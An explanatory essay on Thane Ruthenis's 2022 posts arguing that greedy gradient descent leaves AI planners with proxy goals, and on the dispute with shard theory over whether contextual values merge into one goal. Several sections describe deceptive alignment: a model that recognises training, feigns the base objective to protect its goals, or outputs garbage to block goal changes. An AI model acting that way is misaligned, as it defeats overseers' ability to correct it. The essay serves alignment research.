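# Thane Ruthenis's "Greed Is the Root of This Evil" and the dispute with shard theory over whether contextual values survive in a general agent

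## Background: shard theory and what Ruthenis disputes

In *Greed Is the Root of This Evil*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 October 2022, Thane Ruthenis argues that the standard way of training neural networks tends to produce AI systems with the wrong goals. "Greed" refers to how gradient descent, the training algorithm, makes only changes that immediately improve a network's performance. According to Ruthenis, this fills the network with crude stand-ins for the goal it is supposed to learn, and a general planner that develops later adopts them as its own goals.

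Two further posts, in November and December, turned the argument into a disagreement with shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope had set out that September. Shard theory is an account of how people and AI systems acquire values. The two sides disagree about whether an AI that learns many values, each active only in certain situations, would keep them once it became generally intelligent, or whether they would eventually merge into something like a single goal.

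### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training starts from random parameters and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is its gradient and η sets the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times or more. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a random sample of the data, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the abbreviation Ruthenis uses.

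The formula has no term for what a change might make possible later. Ruthenis describes SGD as following the locally steepest path from random parameters to good performance, which is not necessarily the shortest path.

In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment and a reward function, written R, scores what happens. The reward can be points in a video game or ratings from human overseers. Training makes the computations that preceded high reward more likely to recur. David Udell, who worked on shard theory with Turner and Pope's group, points out in *Shard Theory* (August 2022) that the network's own actions partly determine what it observes next. An agent therefore has some influence over its future training. The base objective is whatever the training process scores the network on, whether a reward or something else.

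Ruthenis sorts what a network learns into a world-model and a policy. The world-model holds the regularities of the environment, such as what a cat looks like. The policy is what the network does in response to them, and its rules can only respond to things that the world-model already represents. A network with almost no world-model can only learn rules as simple as closing one's eyes at a bright light. Once it has a concept of a cat, it can learn rules about cats, and much later it can learn rules about what a social group will do several steps from now. Ruthenis usually calls these rules heuristics, and treats them as the same thing as Turner and Pope's "shards".

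### Shard theory

Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope a PhD student at Oregon State University. They started from how people learn, and the podcast AXRP (2023) described their approach as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. They assume that most of the cortex starts out wired more or less at random, that the brain learns by predicting its own next inputs, and that an inborn reward system reinforces whatever thoughts led to reward. They define a value as an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not others. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke, and over time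 these grow into a lasting influence on what the person does around friends.

Turner and Pope give the example of a baby with a pouch of apple juice. They assume the genome supplies a circuit that produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. When the baby happens to grab the pouch and sip, the reward strengthens the computations that led to the sip. At this age, those computations amount to a reflex to reach for a juice pouch in the middle of the visual field.

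Later, the baby has a basic world-model and can represent juice that is out of sight. It happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and the old reflex fires. Reward now also strengthens turning around when the baby believes there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby has a juice-shard, a cluster of computations that all steer towards juice and depend on the concept of juice in its world-model instead of on a particular pattern of light.

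Once the baby can plan, its shards influence which plan it settles on, which Turner and Pope describe as bidding. An active juice-shard affects the planner in ways that, in the past, made plans ending in juice more likely. Turner and Pope guess that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is one, and that shards do not have private world-models, so they warn against picturing shards as little agents negotiating with each other.

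The juice-shard steers towards juice, not towards the reward that built it. When the baby got its sugar, the active computations were about juice pouches. None of them was a prediction that some action would set off the sugar circuit, so the reward could not strengthen such a prediction. On this account, an adult with a juice-shard who understood that an electrode could trigger the circuit directly would still be inclined against using it, because that future contains less juice. Turner and Pope allow that people can also form shards that value pleasure itself.

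Turner and Pope use this dependence on context to explain much of human behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount of money to save a child far away. Turner and Pope argue that past rewards for helping children came mostly face to face, so the relevant shards are most active there. This is an explanation after the fact, and they acknowledge results that fit the theory badly, including one from an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons.

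### Which claims are in dispute

Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC in December 2022, broke shard theory down into nine theses. Chan wrote as an outsider and expected to have misdescribed the group's views in places, but the list is useful for locating the disagreement:

1. An agent is best understood as a collection of shards.
2. Most shards are about concepts in the world-model, not raw sensations.
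3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what the trained agent pursues.
5. Agentic shards, meaning those that pursue a goal strategically in every context, will seize power.
6. The values that an agent ends up with depend heavily on the path that training took, and little on the network's architecture.
7. Developers can reliably shape those values by varying the rewards.
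8. The gap between the reward and what the agent learns to value is not a separate problem for alignment.
9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form.

Ruthenis mostly accepts that an agent is made up of shards and that reward is a poor guide to what the agent pursues. Ruthenis also agrees that a lot depends on the path of training, but draws a pessimistic conclusion from it. *Value Formation*, the November post, describes a process so convoluted that developers could not follow it in practice, let alone steer it. That contradicts the claim that they can reliably shape an agent's final values.

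Ruthenis and shard theorists disagree more sharply about inner misalignment, a mismatch between the base objective and the goal that a trained model pursues. Shard theorists accept that the mismatch will occur. As Chan reports their view, the flaws in a bad reward function and the learned goal's departures from it can cancel out in predictable ways, so the agent ends up with decent values even though nobody managed to write them down. In his October essay, Ruthenis treats the mismatch as the central danger.

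Shard theorists already concede, in their thesis about agentic shards, that not all contextual values survive. Chan gives the example of a "be healthy" shard that steers someone away from the candy store, so the candy-shard never activates, never gets reinforced, and fades over time. In Udell's more elaborate example, someone dislikes an egotistical streak in themselves and turns down an offer from a top-ranked law school because going there would feed it. This would be an odd choice for an agent with one fixed goal, given how useful the money from a prestigious legal career would be. It makes sense if the agent has several values and some of them can foresee how the school would change the balance between them.

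Chan expected agents to become more coherent as they develop but was unsure about the mechanism, which might look like a power grab among shards or more like shards "merging and reconciling". The second possibility resembles what Ruthenis calls value compilation, in which an agent infers the goals behind its heuristics and combines them into fewer, more abstract ones.

Chan also complained that nobody had precisely defined a shard or given a procedure for finding one in a network. This weakens Ruthenis's forecasts as much as Turner and Pope's, since they all concern what happens to shards, which no one could yet identify.

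### The hope for alignment, and the wrapper-mind

Turner and Pope mostly left AI alignment out of their September post, but Udell had already explained why shard theory might be good news for it. If training can give an AI some shards that value what people value, those shards will bargain on humanity's behalf as the system gets smarter, even if it also has many alien shards. Udell calls the shards that share human values "our representatives on the inside". They might win only a small share of influence over the future, but the future is so large that even this would be very valuable. Alignment would then be a matter of degree, and partial success would still be useful. The argument is modeled on ordinary people, who care about their friends without organizing their lives around maximizing friendship.

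Udell's version of this hope allows for an AI that maximizes something. Udell writes that, with perfect negotiation, the shards together would act much like an agent maximizing a blended utility function, a single ranking of possible worlds with a term for each shard. The hope requires that the terms concerning people keep some weight in that function.

The opposite picture is the wrapper-mind, an AI with a single final goal that nothing inside the system can change. An outermost loop serves this goal and decides which of the AI's abilities to use and when. A chess routine inside the system may aim to win chess games, and it accounts for the AI's skill at chess, but the outer loop decides whether to play. The idea comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who asked in *Why Assume AGIs Will Optimize for Fixed Goals?* (June 2022) why so much writing on alignment took this design for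 granted. Nostalgebraist objected that humans are not built like this. People's goals change over the years, often with their approval, and this did not stop humans from far outstripping other apes. A reply under the post described an alternative close to shard theory, in which real learning systems have something like a spread of possible goals that depends strongly on the situation and shifts as new situations come up.

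A week later, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) named such a system a "wrapper-mind" and explained why it would be so bad. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a topic in physics, at thirty. A wrapper-mind would have the thirty-year-old's abilities, and eventually far greater ones, but would always use them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. A goal that mostly matched ours would not help much, because a powerful optimizer tends to push whatever its goal leaves out to extremes. This contrasts most sharply with Udell's hope, because a roughly right value is worth having as one of several but may be worth very little as the only one.

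### Where Ruthenis stands

Ruthenis accepts much of shard theory. An earlier post, *Broad Picture of Human Values*, credits it with the "crucial insights" behind Ruthenis's own account of human values, and a footnote in *Value Formation* calls it "basically correct". *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, the December post, grants that shard theory describes a real stage in how an agent's values develop.

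Ruthenis denies that development tends to end at this stage. Training and the agent's own reflection both push towards a more unified set of goals, and a concern for people might not survive intact. The AI could conclude that it only ever valued humans as an instance of something more abstract, and then accept a substitute. Ruthenis does not expect this process to produce a perfectly clean wrapper-mind, and says it could stop halfway, as it seems to have done in humans.

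Leon Lang raised a related possibility in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, while agreeing with much of the theory. An agent that plans competently for a few outcomes closely tied to reward might unlearn its older heuristics, since they would no longer help. Small errors in the few goals that remained could then have enormous effects. Lang offered this as an open question, whereas Ruthenis has an argument for it, spread over three posts:

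- *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* (October 2022) argues that greedy training leaves a general planner with proxy goals, and that the likely result is deceptive alignment, in which a model serves the base objective during training only to protect different goals of its own.
- *Value Formation* (November 2022) describes value compilation, the step in which the planner merges its contextual goals.
- *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (December 2022) argues that training in sufficiently varied environments pushes agents towards a single governing goal.

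The October essay does not mention value compilation, and neither Turner nor Pope is among the people who commented on it.

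## How greedy training could leave a planner with proxy goals

The October essay begins by arguing that a network learns simple concepts first. Complex concepts build on them, so a gradient towards a complex concept appears only once the simpler ones are in place. The base objective usually depends on a complex concept. For an image classifier, that concept might be the English name of the animal in the picture, which is far removed from raw pixels. Ruthenis compares this to evolution, which selected Stone Age humans for passing on their genes although they had no concept of a gene.

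Every step of gradient descent has to improve performance. Training therefore can't take the direct route of building the world-model first and adding rules for action once it contains the concept that the base objective depends on, because building the world-model alone wouldn't improve performance. Training instead produces proxies, which are heuristics that respond to features the network can already represent and that happen to correlate with the target.

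Later the network may learn the target concept. By then its proxies together approximate the target fairly well, so new heuristics for the target would add little, and training would have to develop them from scratch. The gradient towards them is therefore weak, which machine learning researchers call gradient starvation.

### How much a proxy weakens the signal

A small calculation, which is not in any of Ruthenis's posts, shows roughly how large the effect is. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive if the sum favours the right answer and grows with confidence in that answer. If the target feature is always right, the size of the gradient on its weight is the average of 1/(1 + e^m) over the examples. At the start every margin is 0, so the gradient is 0.5.

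Now suppose the classifier has already learned a proxy that is right in 95% of cases, and that the proxy gives a margin of 3 when right and −3 when wrong. The gradient for the target is about 0.047 when the proxy is right and 0.953 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.95 × 0.047 + 0.05 × 0.953, or about 0.093. The average gradient has fallen by more than four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from the 5% of cases the proxy gets wrong.

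But what remains is enough for the model to learn the target eventually, so starvation here only delays that learning. On its own, the proxy's margin settles near 3, because beyond that point extra confidence would add more loss on the proxy's mistakes than it would remove elsewhere. The weight on the target keeps growing, and with enough training the proxy's share of the decision shrinks towards zero.

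The delay depends on how often the proxies fail. If a collection of heuristics is jointly right in 99.5% of cases, the gradient for the target drops to about 0.01. If the heuristics never fail in training, the gradient approaches zero as confidence grows, and nothing in the data favours the target over the proxies. Ruthenis's argument depends on something close to this last case.

### Evidence for gradient starvation

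The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They took photographs of cats and dogs, brightened the dogs, darkened the cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified the altered photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of the originals right, which is worse than chance. They also proved a version of the effect for a simplified network. Suppose one feature appears in every member of a class, and a second, equally reliable feature appears in a tenth of them. By the time the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the common feature, it can be at most 72% confident about an example with only the rare one.

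In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition of the effect. They treated a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters and split the training data into separate features, each with a strength s. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers z₂, the trained network's response to feature 2, or in symbols dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. They proved that this happens in two-class problems with the standard cross-entropy loss, provided that the features overlap in the training examples and feature 1 is the stronger one. The proof covers only two features, so the evidence for larger numbers of features is experimental.

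In one of them, the task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers coloured the digits so that colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. With spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs that the researchers designed to stop one feature from crowding out another, the scores were 70.0% and 68.4%. This supports Ruthenis less than it seems to, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape could. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour was right 80% or 90% of the time.

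Another experiment is closer to what Ruthenis describes. The task was to sort photographs of celebrities by hair colour, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, so it was partly using gender as a stand-in for hair colour. A version of the same penalty raised the figure for blond men to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three points. The data contained the information needed for the better rule, but ordinary training did not use it.

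Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both give zero loss on the book. In their view, the harm is that the network stops learning once it can follow the arrows, not that it learns to follow them. They also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring the other features protects the network from overfitting if the dominant one works just as well after training.

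Recent work has found similar effects in newer kinds of network. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in a model that learns from several types of input. The dominant type quickly reduced the shared loss, and the gradient for the weaker type faded early. Adding another loss term sustained that gradient. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that in transformers, the networks behind language models, grammatical features dominate the gradient and the model learns meaning much more slowly.

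Starvation is therefore real and common. But all these experiments tested which features a network uses to classify or predict. None involved training an agent and checking which goals it ended up with, so Ruthenis is still extrapolating from features to goals.

### Grokking: when a general solution wins late

Grokking is evidence that early shortcuts do not always block better solutions. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the phenomenon, in which a network memorizes its training data perfectly, fails on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly gets nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic, the kind used for adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues later looked inside such networks and found a structured algorithm that works for any pair of numbers.

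Memorization does weaken the training signal for the general solution at first. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that the gradient towards the underlying structure is at most a multiple of the square root of the loss, so it vanishes as the memorized answers drive the loss to zero. Something other than the loss must then move the model to the general solution. The usual candidate is weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a competition between a memorizing circuit that forms quickly and a general one that forms slowly but is favoured by weight decay because it needs smaller weights.

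Ruthenis says that the accumulated heuristics take up a great many parameters. A planner with one clearly represented goal might need far fewer, so weight decay could remove the heuristics even after the loss had stopped doing so. But weight decay would not favor the intended goal over a simple proxy, because a planner aimed at the proxy would be just as compact. If the proxy never failed in training, the loss would not favor the intended goal either. Grokking is therefore good evidence that early shortcuts can disappear, but much weaker evidence that the intended goal would replace them.

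Grokking is also fragile. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, the range of model sizes that consistently grokked shrank as the arithmetic used larger prime numbers. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, no model size showed delayed generalization in all ten runs. Language models differ further from these toy networks because they see most of their training text only about once, and it comes from many mixed sources, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless reports delayed generalization in their grasp of grammar.

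### What happens when the planner arrives

The next step in the October essay is general-purpose search, a planner that can take any goal stated in terms of the world-model and look for actions that achieve it. Ruthenis expects it to develop late, since planning is complex to learn and of little use without a rich world-model. The network could develop it as part of its own policy, or could first learn it as part of its model of how humans plan.

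In principle the planner makes the heuristics unnecessary, since it can work out for itself whatever they do. An intelligent designer would aim it at the base objective and discard the heuristics. Ruthenis argues that gradient descent would not, because knowing what a goal is differs from knowing how to pursue it. If evolution could rewrite geneticists' minds so that they cared only about spreading their genes, they would already know what a gene is but would still need years to become good at spreading their own, perhaps by retraining as businesspeople to promote the sperm donor companies they had invested in.

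The heuristics already contain this kind of practical knowledge, so the easiest improvement is to have the planner do what they were doing, only better. A heuristic that used to trigger an action gradually becomes a goal that the planner pursues, which makes it a mesa-objective.

Training can now improve performance by correcting these goals or by strengthening the planner, and Ruthenis expects it mostly to strengthen the planner. The goals are spread over many parameters and already fit the base objective well, so small corrections bring small gains, whereas a slightly better planner does better at almost everything. Ruthenis's analogy is the difference in success between people with IQs of 110 and 140, whose brains are presumably similar.

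This works until the planner is strong enough to find plans that satisfy the proxies but score badly on the base objective. Strengthening the planner further then makes performance worse, so training has to correct the goals. Once the goals fit again, training goes back to strengthening the planner, and the two phases alternate.

According to Ruthenis, the alternation ends when the model understands that it is in training. It can then work out what training rewards and do that to protect its own goals. From then on, becoming more capable improves its training performance, while correcting its goals improves it very little. A clever enough model might even produce garbage whenever it noticed training changing its goals, so that the gradient never favoured the change.

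Training therefore corrects goals only within a limited range of capability, where the planner is strong enough to expose the flaws in its goals but not yet able to hide them. Ruthenis believes that this range is narrow, that models pass through it quickly, and that deceptive alignment is therefore the default outcome. The essay doesn't estimate the width of the range, which it lists as an open question along with whether developers could extend it. The logistic example suggests that developers could get more corrections within the range by adding cases where the proxy fails, since most corrections come from those cases.

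### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Ruthenis thinks it plausible that a system either has general-purpose search or lacks it, with nothing in between. Part of the argument rests on the meaning of "general", since nothing can be more than general and anything less doesn't deserve the name. That definition doesn't establish how a network develops general-purpose search. A network could look two steps ahead before it looks twenty, or plan routes through mazes before it can make plans involving people. In Ruthenis's own account, training gives the planner more memory and processing power bit by bit, so even there planning ability comes in degrees.

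Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tells a story about training an AI to value diamonds. The story has no sharp threshold. The AI's planner grows out of simple heuristics that feed into one another, and on close inspection the AI's general intelligence consists of "streams of interwoven heuristics".

A planner that appears suddenly does so after many heuristics have formed, whereas one that develops gradually would operate while they were still forming. Flaws in the gradual planner's goals could show up while it was too weak to conceal them, which would give training longer to correct those flaws. Proxies would still come first, though, so gradual development weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

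### What if the model understands the goal first?

Ruthenis assumes that a network acquires goals before it has a good grasp of what training rewards. In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, DavidW (2023) argues that the order could well be the reverse. Developers usually pretrain a large model on text before they train it to carry out tasks. By then it probably has a decent concept of, say, following instructions within ethical limits. Once it starts to pursue goals, the simplest change is to point it at that concept, and nothing in training favors building and maintaining a separate proxy.

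This is close to the direct route that Ruthenis rules out. Pretraining makes it possible by scoring the model on prediction, so every improvement to the world-model counts as progress.

DavidW also thinks that training can still correct a model with a proxy goal. To be deceptively aligned, a model must pursue goals, care about the long term, understand the base objective and know that it is in training. If it understands the base objective but lacks long-term goals or doesn't yet know that it is in training, it has no reason to pretend, so examples where the proxy and the base objective call for different actions will change its goal. This is the same range of capability in which Ruthenis thinks a model can be corrected, and DavidW suggests making use of it by supplying such examples from the start of training. In the follow-up essay *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, published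 under the name David Wheaton, DavidW adds that long-term goals and awareness of training are very unlikely to emerge during pretraining.

A commenter asked how good the early understanding has to be, since a rough concept of the goal might be another proxy. DavidW replied that a model can't fake the real goal if it can't distinguish that goal from its own version of it. Training would then respond to each mistake by refining the model's existing concept, which is a smaller change than building a second one. The same commenter pointed out that human ratings are a flawed base objective, because a model that understands them will also understand the raters' biases. DavidW's argument is persuasive against deceptive alignment in pretrained models. It is weaker support for the claim that such models would have the goals their developers intended, and weaker still when applied to an agent that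 learns everything through reward from the beginning.

Gradient starvation even helps if the first goal to form is a good one. In Turner's story, developers reward an already pretrained AI for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. A diamond-shard forms early and reliably earns reward. This gives the concept of a diamond "job security", because stranger concepts that might have replaced it get little gradient. One commenter doubted that early learning has such a strong effect on very large networks, where each update is tiny. If the commenter is right, there is less reason for both Turner's hope and Ruthenis's fear.

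### Proposed remedies

Ruthenis writes that an algorithm that took the shortest path to good performance, rather than the steepest, would more or less solve inner misalignment, but calls this "a pipe dream". In the comments, Jobst Heitzig proposed a step toward such an algorithm and suggested calling it "stochastic cone descent". At each point, it would consider every direction within some fixed angle of the steepest one and choose the one that stayed closest to the starting parameters.

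Ruthenis replied that this was comparable to Momentum or Adam, two standard refinements of gradient descent, and would leave the greed in place. In Ruthenis's view, only designing the AI by hand would really take the shortest path. Heitzig correctly objected that neither Momentum nor Adam takes account of the distance from the start, but Ruthenis is right that the method would still be greedy. Any direction less than 90 degrees from the steepest one still lowers the loss immediately, so the method would never accept a step that helps only later. The choice of algorithm may matter in other ways. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) studies conditions under which learning a general rule depends on the optimizer.

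The essay's first remedy, which seems to come from Turner's diamond story, is to train a model on one objective and then switch to another whose concept it already understands. The old heuristics become useless, so the gradient should be able to attach new ones directly to the intended concept. John Wentworth, a researcher who works on how minds form concepts, objected that this requires perfect training on the new objective. If the people giving rewards sometimes mistake glass for diamond, the steepest gradient leads towards things that look like diamonds to humans. Turner expects occasional mistakes only to weaken the diamond-shard. That seems reasonable for random mistakes, but the network can learn a consistent one. Ruthenis also worries that heuristics for seeking power would survive the switch, because power is useful for almost any objective, and that the model might end up caring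 about little else.

The second remedy is more ambitious. It relies on a "pragmascope", a tool that Wentworth had proposed but nobody had built, which would list all the natural concepts in a body of data. The plan has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the data while heavily penalizing any circuit that matches nothing on the list. This should remove heuristics and leave a clean world-model.
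2. Continue until the world-model is good enough to contain general-purpose search, as part of its model of humans.
3. Train the model to obey commands, with a looser version of the same penalty and another on complexity.

The result should be an AI that works out what a person means by a command and then plans how to carry it out. Ruthenis warns against also penalizing slow computation, which is often proposed to prevent deception, because that would favour quick built-in heuristics. Ruthenis found the plan suspiciously good but could not see the flaw.

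Erik Jenner found a problem in the last step. A clean world-model removes the old proxies but doesn't select the right goal. A good model of humans can predict both a command's literal meaning and what the person meant by it, so the reward has to determine which one the AI follows. Rewarding literal obedience would produce a literal-minded AI. Even with a good reward, many other goals would be easy to express in the same world-model and would score just as well, such as maximizing the number in the AI's reward register.

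Charlie Steiner questioned whether greed is the problem at all. Developers want to train on cases where the AI obeys people in the way they want, but they can only collect cases where human observers think it does. A better learner will fit those data more closely, and so learn to satisfy the observers, by deceiving them if necessary. Many alignment plans depend on training that stops at simpler, more human-like interpretations, and Steiner wrote that "we want SGD to be bad and get stuck on heuristics". Steiner suggested instead letting people's feedback shape how the AI models them, or building in a preference for human-like concepts.

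Ruthenis's later work keeps the first half of the second remedy. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that advanced AIs will probably hold their world-model in a separate module, built from concepts people can recognize. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes producing a world-model with no agent attached. An automated process would compress a large dataset into the shortest description it could find in a human-readable language, such as Python. People would then use the result to look for solutions to alignment or ways to enhance human intelligence.

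Ruthenis has dropped the final step, training the model to obey, and now wants to avoid dealing with agents at all, mainly because of doubts that an AI's values would stay stable as it reflected on them. With no reward for obedience, Jenner's question about what to reward no longer arises. The difficulty is now in building the system. One commenter judged that the plan would take a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs that explain data.

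## How a planner could merge contextual goals into one

In the October essay, the planner ends up serving whatever the network's heuristics were already doing, so it has a long list of goals that each matter only in certain situations. *Value Formation* describes a process, value compilation, that would turn this list into a few general goals, or even one. This happens while the agent is thinking, much as a person might reflect on their principles, and gradient descent plays no direct part.

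### How the planner infers goals

The post represents the world-model as a network of variables connected by cause and effect. Heuristics respond to some of these variables, and the planner's goals are target values for those variables.

Each heuristic also signals through a shared channel how strongly it is active, and these signals determine what the agent does when heuristics conflict. The planner can read this channel and the world-model, but it can't see how a heuristic works inside, because training didn't select for heuristics that are easy to understand. So it tracks when each one fires, which ones fire together and what happens afterwards. It can also simulate a situation and check which heuristics respond.

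In the comments, Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest at night who hears a crunching noise and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. On reflection, the camper can put this contextual behaviour into words as "be on guard after a noise like that". They can then ask what the behaviour is for, and conclude that the contextual goal behind it is to keep predators from ambushing them. Knowing the goal is more useful than having the urge, because the camper can now pitch the tent away from a noisy waterfall, watch for movement in the grass or warn a child who has never slept in a forest.

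The post has a symbol for each kind of total:

- **BΣ** is the combination of all the agent's contextual behaviours.
- **GΣ** is the combination of all the contextual goals behind them.

The heuristics together earned a fair amount of reward in training, so GΣ is a reasonable proxy for the base objective R. BΣ is a proxy for GΣ, and so only a proxy of a proxy for R. An agent that pursues GΣ directly should therefore earn more reward than one that only acts out BΣ. Commenting on the post, Turner asked how an agent could "achieve" a behaviour at all. Ruthenis agreed that the phrasing was bad and gave an example. A heuristic for spotting where a predator might hide used to rely on a crude rule, and can now use the planner instead.

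The planner then treats the contextual goals as further clues. Avoiding ambushes, escaping fights one would lose and living where prey is plentiful all suggest a broader goal of avoiding death. That goal, combined with making loved ones happy and gathering resources for the tribe, might suggest a goal of human prosperity. Ruthenis expects the planner to repeat this as long as it finds goals it can merge.

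### Conjunction and disjunction

The planner merges goals by what the post calls conjunction. If two goals together control something further down the causal chain, the planner concludes that controlling it was their purpose and adopts that as its goal instead.

Suppose one goal is to keep a variable x at 2, another is to keep y at 3, and a third variable z equals x + y. Meeting both goals keeps z at 5, so the planner replaces them with a single goal of keeping z at 5, which is about as strong as the two combined. The environment then changes so that z equals x + 2y. With the old goals, the planner would still keep x at 2 and y at 3, and z would rise to 8. With the merged goal, it would instead change x and y, perhaps to 1 and 2, to keep z at 5.

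The agent has stopped caring about x and y. Ruthenis gives the example of a deontologist, who follows moral rules such as never committing murder. She decides that the rule against murder matters to her because she dislikes people dying, and becomes a utilitarian who tries to minimize deaths. She might now be willing to kill a serial killer. In another example, a vain man who grew up rich loves expensive cars and silk pillows. He concludes that he really values signs of high status, and would then happily swap the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

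But it is hard to know what a goal was for. An aversion to murder fits both a dislike of deaths and a wish not to be a killer, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether to kill the serial killer. Ruthenis acknowledges that the same heuristics can be consistent with several versions of GΣ. This may not matter much for people, since any version would be a fair reading of what they want, but for an AI with well-chosen starting values, perhaps only some versions would leave humanity alive.

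If the planner can't merge two goals, the agent keeps both as a disjunction, as it might with taste in fruit and opinions about the Oxford comma, which have nothing obvious in common. If two goals interfere with each other, the planner trades them off according to how strongly each is active. A goal that loses every time disappears. If that goal came from an earlier merger, the planner can split it and try another combination. For example, a smoker whose goal of staying healthy always wins might realize that they smoked to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

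Splitting a goal also helps when an agent finds out that something it cares about doesn't exist. Someone who loses their faith might decide that they had valued God because they wanted a higher purpose and a community, and look for those elsewhere.

The result could be one goal, like a hedonist's desire for pleasure, or a short list of goals that never fully merged. Shard theorists could accept much of this as a description of how people reflect.

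### Reasons to merge

The post argues that an agent whose goals shifted from moment to moment would keep working against itself. Others could exploit it by offering a series of trades that each looked good at the time but together left it worse off. This is a good argument for consistent trade-offs. But a hundred separate goals with fixed exchange rates between them would also be consistent, so the argument doesn't favour a few abstract goals over many concrete ones.

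Ruthenis also argues that an agent in an emergency wouldn't have time to go through a long list of behaviours and resolve every conflict. That applies to a planner that has to think about each item, but heuristics that simply fire are faster than any planner, as Ruthenis says in the comments when explaining why advanced agents would keep them.

A better reason to merge goals is that it could help an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. A utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences could make moral judgements in an alien civilization, whereas someone who had only learned the customs of a small human society would be lost. Turner replied that most human caring doesn't consist of learned customs. People have broad values, such as making others happy, which should carry over to new places without any wrapper-mind. Even if an agent needs an abstract goal, it could add that goal and keep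 the concrete ones, just as the vain man could come to want a yacht and still care about the car.

### The order of mergers, and stopping early

The outcome can depend on the order in which the planner merges goals. Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at spiders, likes reading about spider biology, and wants to flee when a spider is near, with all three dispositions equally strong. They live where spiders are rare but have Internet access, so only the first two come up, and they conclude they like spiders. Then they move to a country full of spiders and discover the fear. They might decide they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it conflicts with an established value. If all three dispositions had come up equally often from the start, they might have concluded spiders are neat but too creepy.

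Strength alone can't explain this, since two equal dispositions outweigh a third in either order. The outcome depends on what the person concludes before the fear appears and how reluctant they are to reopen the question. Ruthenis thinks humans are especially prone to this because a merged value becomes a shard itself. It then receives the reinforcement that used to go to the original shards, which may fade away. An AI with fixed parameters would keep its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad merger and try again. Its final values might then not depend on the order, but they would still be the wrong values, because GΣ was only a proxy for R.

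An agent can also stop value compilation partway and accept the inconsistency that remains, which is how Ruthenis explains why deontologists exist. The agent can do this through heuristics that act on thinking itself, for instance by ruling out any line of reasoning that ends with hating one's friends. These heuristics have an advantage over others, and Ruthenis considers them as likely in AIs as in humans.

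A commenter, Dalcy, asked why the rest of the agent would allow value compilation. If the planner is already pursuing a goal and can see that a merger will abolish it, it has a reason to prevent the merger. Ruthenis replied that each use of the planner is aimed at one problem. Someone running for their life isn't also planning how to protect their fear of death from moral philosophy. The tendency to merge might also be in place before the agent is clever enough to resist it.

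But Ruthenis granted that some people do resist this merging, and suggested that an AI might be safer if its values merged only part of the way. The AI would need some merging to handle new situations, but perhaps developers could copy whatever stops the process in human deontologists and halt it before a concern for people disappeared. Ruthenis thought this "seems promising at first glance", but had been more sceptical of a similar idea in a footnote to the post, because it would require enough control over the AI's mind to align it perfectly anyway. In the comment, Ruthenis comes close to conceding that shard theory's hope could work, provided someone finds out how to stop the merging in time.

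### What could happen to a concern for people

The hope was that a shard that values humans would gain some influence over the agent's final goals. Ruthenis claims that the shard would have to match human values perfectly, because the planner would exploit any imperfection. In his example, an AI has a strong concern for people that happens not to cover torn-off thumbs, and a much weaker shard that favors people losing their fingers. The planner looks for plans that satisfy both, and tearing off thumbs satisfies the weak shard without conflicting with the strong one.

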